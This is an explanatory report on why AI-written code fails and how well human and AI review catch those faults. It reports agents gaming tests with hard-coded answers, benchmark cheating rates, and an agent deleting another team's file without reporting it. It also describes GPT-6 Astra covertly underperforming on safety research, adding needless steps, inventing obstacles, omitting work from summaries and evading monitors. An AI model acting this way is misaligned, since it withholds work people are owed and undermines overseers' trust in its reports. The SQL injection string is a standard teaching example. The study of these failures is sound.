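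The same thing happens with real data. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach. One system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did worse than expected on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and to base its guess on how common pneumonia was there. A system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in the records, but a system meant to help with diagnosis would normally be given images taken before anyone had marked the skin.

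Collecting more pictures doesn't solve the problem, because most cows do stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues described the problem in 2020, and researchers still treat it as unsolved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) begins with a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right.

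A programmer would object to code that identified cows by their green background, but can't spot the same rule in a large network's weights. Testers can check for such a rule using images that break the usual link, such as cows on beaches or moons in the corners where stars usually appear, but they have to suspect the link first. Scans from a new hospital are useful tests because they may break links that nobody suspected.

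### Rules that tie on the test

Sometimes a good rule and a bad one both fit the data, and chance determines which one training finds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, just as one equation with two unknowns can have many solutions.

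The online shop's fraud rule can show how this works. Suppose the shop also records whether an order goes to a parcel locker, and that in the first year all 200 night orders went to lockers and no daytime order did. The model now has two weights to learn:

score = a + w₁ × night + w₂ × locker

The two columns are identical, so only the sum of the weights affects the error. Any pair that adds up to 0.75 fits the data perfectly well. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Developers usually start training from small random weights. The table shows two runs that differ only in their starting weights.

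| | Starting weights (night, locker) | Final weights (night, locker) | Correct in first year | Correct after opening abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.575, 0.175 | 920 of 1,000 | 620 of 1,000 |
| Run B | −0.2, 0.2 | 0.175, 0.575 | 920 of 1,000 | 920 of 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the shop's 300 new honest night orders come from abroad and go to people's homes. Run A's rule scores each of these orders 0.05 + 0.575 = 0.625 and holds it, while Run B's rule scores each one 0.225 and lets it through. No test on first-year orders could have told the two rules apart.

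D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' records. They trained models repeatedly and varied only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Ordinary test scores hardly changed, but scores on stress tests, which probe behaviour under particular difficult conditions, varied in every application. This variation distinguishes these failures from the asthma rule, because when the data themselves mislead, every copy of a model should go wrong in the same way.

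A stress test can compare results for different groups of people, degrade the input (by adding noise to an image, for example), or change one detail and see whether the answer changes. The shop could use the last kind to choose between its two runs, by submitting the same home-delivery order at noon and at three in the morning. Run A holds the second order and run B doesn't. The shop can then choose run B, which is no less accurate on its old records. D'Amour and colleagues also thought that better-behaved models need not score worse on ordinary tests.

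Coding agents can produce the same kind of tie, since they may write different rules for the same request. A programmer who saw both versions would notice the difference at once and ask which was right, but the team normally sees only one.

### Changing conditions

A rule can also start out right and become wrong without anyone changing it. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from people's Google searches. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Three-week-old official figures gave a better estimate of current flu levels than the service did. Lazer and his colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine had contributed to the errors by altering what people searched for.

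Reading the rule would not have helped much, because the change happened outside it. Comparing its estimates with doctors' reports did reveal the problem. This check is possible only when the correct answers eventually come from another source, and some systems interfere with the data needed to check them.

The shop's fraud check can do this if the shop retrains it every year. After opening abroad, the shop holds and cancels all 500 night orders. Nobody finds out which were honest, so the records list all 500 as fraud. After retraining on those records, the rule gives night orders a score of 1.00, up from 0.80, and daytime orders 0.08. Going by the shop's records, the managers would see accuracy rise from 92% to 96%, although actual accuracy fell to 62% that year.

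To get out of this loop, the shop has to let through some orders that it would rather hold. If it released a random 25 of the 500 night orders, about 17 would be honest and about eight fraudulent. The shop would lose money on the frauds, but it would learn that it has been turning away mostly honest customers. An engineer who only reviewed the code would have no reason to suggest releasing them.

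### Test gaming

So far nobody's tests have been under attack. Test gaming means making the tests pass without doing what they were meant to check, and coding agents do it too. Suppose the shop charges $3 per parcel plus $2 per kilogram. An employee asks an agent for a function that calculates the charge and supplies three tests: 1 kg should cost $5, 3 kg should cost $9 and 10 kg should cost $23. The agent could write this:

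`def shipping(kg): return {1: 5, 3: 9, 10: 23}.get(kg, 0)`

The function looks up the weight in a list of three and returns 0 for any other weight. It passes every test, but then charges nothing for a 4 kg parcel that should cost $11 to ship. One extra test at any other weight, hidden from the agent, would expose the error.

Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For coding tasks, the reward often depends on passing tests. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

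Anyone who reads the shipping function will see its flaw, but gamed code can be much longer. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents large programming tasks with a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature alone. Held-out tests then combined the features, as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. A gap can also appear without cheating, because an agent may have honestly built features that work alone but fail together, and the user still gets a broken program.

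*ImpossibleBench* (2025) removed that ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task. An agent might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but face a test that requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A correct function fails this test, so an agent that passes has cheated. Kellogg (2025) reproduced figures that put the cheating rate at 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. The honest response would have been to point out the contradiction, though an employee ordered to make the tests pass might not do that either.

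Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating here goes beyond gaming a code test and includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

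| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are rough. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, so a team's choice of model matters a lot.

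Low rates of cheating also add up. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan points out that agents encounter opportunities like these many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is about 98%.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the next most honest model 39%, and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These benchmarks are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent will cheat on a particular team's work. Measured rates can also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British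 government's AI Security Institute, treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

People can recognise many kinds of test gaming once something draws their attention to it, which is easier than finding it among thousands of honest changes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used an automatic rule to detect two tricks. One relies on the exit code a program returns when it ends, which can make an unfinished test run look successful. The other uses a settings file that the testing tool loads. The researchers inspected 400 flagged submissions, and all were genuine cases.

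An AI reviewer can do some of that searching. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents problems from programming contests and made it easy to cheat, for example by editing the test file. They compared several ways of detecting cheating and found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, while held-out tests added very little. *SpecBench*, by contrast, relied on held-out tests. A team has reason to use both, because a judge can recognise a lookup table as cheating, and held-out tests can catch broken programs that look like honest attempts.

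Clear instructions also help. The three commercial agents in *EvilGenie* wrote test answers directly into their code at most 2.1% of the time when the problem description was unambiguous, compared with 22% to 44% of the time when it was ambiguous. If the description doesn't make clear what the code should do, copying the expected answers may be the only way an agent can find to pass the tests.

Agents can also copy someone else's answer. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects that fixed the bug long ago. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) therefore cut its agents off from the internet, so they couldn't download the official fix or a newer version of the software.

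### Requirements nobody wrote down

Code can pass fair tests without cheating and still be unacceptable. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers came from three projects in the SWE-bench collection.

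The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Much of the rejection must therefore reflect taste or standards that have since changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions, and others for breaking code elsewhere or not fixing the reported problem.

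The comparison was not entirely fair to the models, because each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thought better instructions could remove many of the objections. But it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally have counted against a change. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half is probably too high for current models.

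Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request check one particular solution and may reject another that solves the same problem. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed model-written changes that the tests had rejected for 27 problems, and would have accepted the model's work for only one of those problems.

Project conventions are at least visible to a maintainer. A security requirement may not occur to anyone until an attacker exploits its absence. Suppose the shop's staff ask for a page where customers can look up their orders by name, and the agent builds the database request like this:

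`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

If a web page pastes a visitor's input directly into a database query, a test that looks up "Smith" will still find Smith's orders. But a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the page lists every customer's orders. Programmers have known about this attack for decades. One with any security training would recognise the vulnerable line, and automatic scanners look for it too. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable to a known kind of attack. They had chosen tasks where such mistakes were likely, and the models behind Copilot have changed completely since then, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

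Heavy use can also reveal faults that small tests miss. Code that an AI agent writes to find duplicate orders might compare every order with every other. A test with ten orders requires 45 comparisons and finishes instantly, but a million orders require about 500 billion, which would take nearly six days at a million comparisons a second. Reviewers with some experience watch for code like this, but a test with a million made-up orders is a more dependable way to find it.

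### Mistakes that later code copies

Agents tend to imitate the code already in a program. This is usually what people want, but it also means that agents can copy a mistake into later code. Suppose nobody questions the shop's line that treats orders before 5 a.m. as suspicious when it is added. The next month, an agent writing a refund check copies the condition. Other agents then use it to withhold discount codes and to choose which customers must confirm their phone number.

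Each of these changes looks reasonable to a reviewer because it matches the existing code. By the time somebody discovers the problem with customers abroad, the condition is in six places. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each copy, the chance of finding all six is 53%. Any copy it misses will keep rejecting honest customers after the team believes it has fixed the fault.

GitClear, a company that analyses changes to code, reported in 2025 that copied lines had risen from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. AI assistants spread during the same years and probably contributed, but GitClear's figures don't separate generated code from code that people typed. Duplication makes faults harder to repair, though it doesn't necessarily cause them.

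Test gaming may spread in a similar way when several agents share code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* sets up experiments in which one agent's cheating could pass to another. Documents written for agents carry the same risk, since an agent that follows an outdated instruction file will repeat the file's mistake in every task.

Software is better than people at finding exact copies, and teams can run a duplicate finder on every change. They can also keep each rule in one shared function, so that corrections are made in only one place. Agents are good at this kind of tidying when asked. But a duplicate finder can't detect that the original condition was wrong, and its first reviewer was best placed to question it.

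### Covert underperformance

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers began to complain about the company's GPT-6 Astra model. It added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on testing models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In each pair, one version presented the work as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the others. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both.

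Open refusals accounted for little of this. A gap of 5 percentage points remained after OpenAI excluded them, and 4.7 points remained after it also excluded every case where Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only after OpenAI removed all the cases in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as reporting that its misbehaviour monitors had not flagged most of the original incidents.

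OpenAI found no evidence that Astra had a strategy to obstruct safety research. OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, because some of the work, such as training a model to evade monitoring, sounds harmful. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which is consistent with that explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One of the automatic graders in that training sometimes scored covert underperformance higher than both open refusal and complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

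A reviewer could read Astra's code line by line and find no fault, because the problem is the work that Astra didn't do. A programmer who ran out of time or ideas would leave the same gaps. In one case, Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention this in its summary. A reader could have caught that by comparing the export with the request. It is harder to notice that Astra abandoned a working solution, because the reader would have to know that the solution had been working.

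A few tasks are also not enough to detect a difference between 10% and 16%. If every graded item were an independent result, OpenAI would have needed about 490 items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Most teams couldn't run such an experiment on their own work, but they can give a stalled task to a different model, as the frustrated researcher did.

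### Human programmers and newer models

People wrote brittle software long before AI did. The attack on the order page works on the kind of code people have been writing since the 1990s, and programmers under pressure have always found ways to make a failing test pass. Students who memorise a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than students who understand it, which Geirhos and colleagues regard as a form of shortcut learning. A fair comparison therefore needs a human baseline. In METR's study, the same maintainers also rejected about a third of the human work, so not every rejected change can be blamed on the models.

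Even if generated code had fewer faults per line, the total number of faults could rise because there is much more code. Suppose an engineer used to merge code containing 10 serious faults a year, and now merges eight times as much code with half as many faults per line. The team would then have 40 serious faults a year to find.

Some of these failures have become less common in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that comparison is less direct because Flash models are built to be small and cheap. *EvilGenie* had already found in 2025 that cheating was declining among Anthropic's reasoning models, but it could not rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks, since models cheat less on problems they can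 solve.

METR's results also improved from model to model, though unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the remaining objections were only about code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. Test scores seemed to be rising nearly 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the evidence was weak and depended on which models METR included.

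Better coding models will help less with shortcuts and changing conditions, because those faults come from the data and the world. A model that writes perfect code can still fit a rule to the shop's misleading records. It might also check with the employee whether the shop plans to sell abroad, which would be an improvement, provided it discloses what information it lacks. Newer models have not consistently become better at this. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, yet OpenAI found that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). An employee who reads only the agent's report, and not the code, would be unable to tell that anything was missing.

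## What human reviewers catch and what happens in practice

A person who reads a change before it merges may notice what the tests missed and what the agent left out of its report. Long before AI wrote code, researchers disagreed about how often reviewers notice such things.

### Review before AI

In 2013, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft, where managers and developers both said its main purpose was to find defects. The researchers sorted 570 review comments. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logical errors such as a wrong condition. About twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviewers said the hardest part of the job was understanding the change.

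Two years later, Jacek Czerwonka and two colleagues at Microsoft published *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. They reported that about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. Reviewers wrote more useful comments when they already knew the code.

The title claims more than the figures support. One comment that prevents a data leak may be worth more than a hundred about variable names. Counting comments also doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers need programs whose faults they already know. Victor Basili and Richard Selby ran an experiment with such programs in the 1980s. The professional programmers in it found more faults by reading the code than by either of two testing methods, though the programs were only a few hundred lines long.

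In 2014, Shane McIntosh and colleagues estimated that parts of three open-source projects had up to two extra defects after release if few of their changes were reviewed, and up to five extra if reviewers hardly took part in the discussion. Developers may have neglected these parts in other ways too, so poor review may not have caused all the extra defects.

### The size of a change

Many teams follow a rule that nobody should review more than about 400 lines of code at a time. The rule comes from a 2006 study by Jason Cohen of SmartBear, a company that sells review software. SmartBear recorded 2,500 reviews by about 50 programmers at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in long changes than in short ones, and those who read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer than average. Cohen recommended reading 200 to 400 lines at a sitting and stopping after 60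 to 90 minutes.

Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco changes contained. Long changes may have had fewer defects per line to begin with, for instance because they contained a lot of repetitive code. The 400-line rule is sensible, but it is not a measured limit of human attention.

Pull requests written with AI tend to be longer. According to LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, a quarter of the pull requests that people wrote with AI help had more than 400 lines, whereas a quarter of those written without it had more than 157. For pull requests from agents, the figure was about 290. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, recommends keeping pull requests below 300 lines.

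The total amount of code to review is a bigger problem than the length of any one change, because a team can split a long change into short ones. At 400 lines an hour, a colleague needs 15 minutes a day to review an engineer's 100 daily lines. With the eightfold growth at Anthropic, the review takes two hours a day, and with 45-fold growth it takes more than 11 hours.

### Automation bias

Reviewers with enough time may still trust a machine too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, and they studied it in pilots well before they studied it in programmers. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag a problem that the gauges clearly showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges.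 Many also followed the aid's wrong instructions when the gauges contradicted them.

The first kind of mistake is an omission error and the second a commission error. A code reviewer makes an omission error if they stop looking because an AI reviewer flagged nothing, and a commission error if they merge an AI reviewer's "fix" for code that already worked.

In a 2024 experiment with 29 experienced programmers, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues gave some of them a language model's review of the code before they started their own. These programmers agreed with most of what the model had flagged and concentrated on the places it pointed to, instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported a larger number of minor problems than programmers who worked without the model's review, but not a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

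Experiments on people who write code with AI are less consistent. In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests did better. In a study led by Gustavo Sandoval, 58 students wrote a program in C, and the AI-assisted group introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Confidence seems to be a poor guide, as it was when Kaufman and colleagues had programmers judge assertions.

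These experiments used models that are now old, and better models could change the results in either direction. A reviewer who finds something wrong in every fifth change has a reason to keep reading carefully. If the model improves until only one change in 200 is faulty, someone who reviews ten a day will get a faulty one about once a month. There are fewer faults to miss, but the reviewer has also learned that looking for them usually turns up nothing.

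### When a person and an AI do worse together

A company that requires a person to approve AI's work presumably expects the pair to do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested that expectation in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combining 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Together they did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so AI usually helped people, but in many of those experiments the AI would have done even better by itself.

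Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a large difference to how well they did together. In one experiment, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In another, people identified birds in pictures correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People who are better at a task also seem to be better at telling when to overrule the AI. Combinations did worse on tasks where people chose between options than on tasks where they created something.

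Approving a change is a decision, so the result seems to count against human approval wherever AI reviewers are more accurate than people. But most of those experiments asked for a single answer, such as "fake" or "genuine", whereas two code reviewers can each find different bugs and a team can fix all of them.

The number of faulty changes a team stops therefore depends on how it combines human and AI review. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 70 of 100 faulty changes, and a person reading alone would spot 50. If the person only rules on the AI's flags and wrongly dismisses one in five, the team stops 56 faulty changes, fewer than the AI would have stopped by itself. If the person instead reads each change before seeing the AI's comments, either of them can stop it, and their mistakes are independent, the team stops 85. This second arrangement also delays more good changes and requires a person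 to read every change in full.

### Reviews on GitHub

All this assumes that somebody reviews the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, other agents alone reviewed 59%, people and agents together 31%, and people alone 10%.

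These figures suggest that people check AI's work much less than each other's, but the difference largely disappears when the comparison is limited to the same repositories. The last two columns of the table cover only the repositories in the collection that also had human-written pull requests.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
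|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Human reviewers only, as a share of those reviewed | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |

In the shared repositories, agents' changes received a review slightly more often than people's, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of both. The low overall rate comes from the other repositories. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 pull requests there, of which 74% had no recorded review and only 10% had a human reviewer. Many of those projects may have hardly anyone available to review code, whoever writes it, so comparing 61% with 34.5% would mostly compare different kinds of project.

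In the shared repositories, human-written changes were still three times as likely as agents' changes to have only human reviewers. About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test may have read the whole change or only the test result.

The records only partly show what anyone read. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read it carefully and approved it silently, and they count "looks good to me" as human review. They did not adjust for the size of the changes, and agents may have submitted smaller ones. The data are also old. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses a matched sample from the same collection, in which the median agent pull request dates from June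 2025.

More recent work has found smaller gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Reviewers looked at about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when every contributor is weighted equally, which suggests that it comes from people who submit many AI-written changes.

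A team's review rate can depend a lot on whether it is averaged over changes or over people. In a team of ten, nine people might each submit ten changes and have eight reviewed, while the tenth submits 110 and has 33 reviewed. The team reviews 52.5% of its changes, but the average of the ten people's rates is 75%. The 75% figure describes what usually happens to a person's work, but the 52.5% figure is the better measure of how much unreviewed code the team is running. Accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk had the lowest review rate of all, below 30%.

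Reviewers in those organisations also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than before, on both human-written and AI-written changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a more encouraging trend in the public projects it sampled, where agents' changes were still less likely than people's to receive a review, but their review rate was improving.

Agents' changes also merge faster than people's. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the median time to merge was shorter for agents than for people in every month from about May 2025. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Half of those that merged did so within 1.2 hours, and a quarter within about six minutes. Of 480 rejected attempts, 37% were closed within a day without a human comment, so the record doesn't show why they were rejected.

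Six minutes is long enough to read a ten-line change, but probably not to measure whether it makes a program faster. A quick review alone is weak evidence of carelessness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the difference in review time between agent-written and human-written changes was small, and statistically significant for only two agents, Copilot and Codex. Agents may get more of the easy jobs, such as updating documentation.

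### Review inside companies

Companies can require their employees to review code, but volunteers on GitHub can't require each other to. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies that use Jellyfish, a product that tracks engineering teams' work. Its 14 November 2026 version covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a summary by the software architect Chris Woodruff.

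Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of coding agents using a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted the agents at different times. For example, engineers at a firm that adopts agents in March might go from 10 pull requests a month each to 14, while engineers at a firm without agents go from 10 to 11 over the same period. The second firm's increase is an estimate of what would have happened at the first firm anyway, so they would attribute three of the four extra pull requests to the agents.

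The estimate is right only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. A firm that bought agents because it was about to launch a big product would have written more code anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials take, and that these delays have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

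| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues (finished tasks) | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Chen and Stratton's result for finished tasks has changed between versions. In August, with 718 firms and data up to March 2026, they found no significant increase and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Their November estimate is above 12%. Newer agents may be getting more work finished, but the set of firms also changed, so it is too early to rely on either figure.

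The figures suggest that most companies have not responded to AI by approving everything. With 35.7% more pull requests and 38.6% more comments on each, total comments would rise by about 88%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI wrote 23.3% of comments in March 2026, a figure from an earlier version of the study. Even if AI had written no comments before and a quarter of them afterwards, people would be writing about 40% more than they used to. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes had also nearly doubled.

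A day before reading the study, Woodruff had claimed that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading it. Comments per line fell in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* but appear to have risen at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Woodruff suspects that companies that pay to track their engineers' work are more disciplined than most.

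Reviews can take longer without being more careful. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reported that the average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days in the earlier version of the study. Much of that time passes while the change waits for a reviewer or the reviewer waits for an answer.

### What bug reports miss

If developers submit 35.7% more changes and the number of bug reports per developer stays the same, there are about 26% fewer reports per change. Woodruff takes this as evidence that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes and sending them back. Chen and Stratton's study is consistent with that, but also with agents writing code that is no worse than people's, or with better tests. The study compared firms with and without agents, and distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar firms that differ in whether people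 review the code.

Bug reports are also a narrow measure of quality, because they cover only faults that someone notices and records. A misspelt label and a fault that shuts down a payment system may each count as one report. The customers abroad whose orders the online shop held would probably have gone to another shop without reporting anything, and a security hole goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. The study has no data on outages, although one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned some caused by AI-generated changes. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve AI-generated code.

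One argument for human review is that firms that kept it wrote much more code without a rise in reported bugs. But Chen and Stratton estimate that work on reviewing grew by 43.4% while work on coding fell by 22.7%. Hiring won't easily remove the bottleneck in reviewing, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and new employees don't know it yet.

In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they show why managers will want faster approvals. Woodruff worries that a company can shorten approval times either by making changes easier to understand or by letting people approve what they haven't read.

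Companies that sell tools to developers often report larger effects. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% more time on review and had 9% more bugs. Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) repeats a later Faros AI figure, a 242.7% rise in production incidents per pull request. CodeRabbit counted an average of 10.83 problems in AI-generated pull requests and 6.45 in human ones.

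Some vendor findings are less negative. Jellyfish found that bug fixes made up a larger share of pull requests at firms that used AI heavily, which could mean more bugs or more fixing. It found no comparable rise in changes that undo an earlier change, which developers often make after a serious failure. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that in a survey of 1,528 professionals by GitLab, which sells a development platform, 85% agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. The survey recorded opinions, but Chen and Stratton's measurements are consistent with them.

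### Code written and software released

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar loss between writing and finishing code among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about equally active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared how the two developers' work changed.

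After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, they wrote 741% more lines of code, but submitted only 65% more pull requests and made 20% more releases. The combined effect of all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, was 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines what AI has produced with human effort. How much one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A low value means that extra code is of little use without more human work to go with it. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, x is the amount of code and h the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 before AI. The output is then

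(0.5 × x⁻³ + 0.5 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much code it rises by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further.

The human effort in this model includes much more than review, such as deciding what to build, putting the parts together and choosing when to release them. Developers may also be putting more into each release, in which case counting releases understates what they produce. A tenfold increase in lines may include many that no careful programmer would have written. The pattern fits a shortage of human attention, but it doesn't show that review takes up most of that attention.

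More software also doesn't mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data exclude software that companies build for their own use, which Chen and Stratton's data include.

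### Outages

Large failures get more attention than averages, and people often blame AI for them before anyone knows the cause. In March 2026, the Financial Times linked a series of outages at Amazon's online shop to changes that engineers made with AI's help. It also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code.

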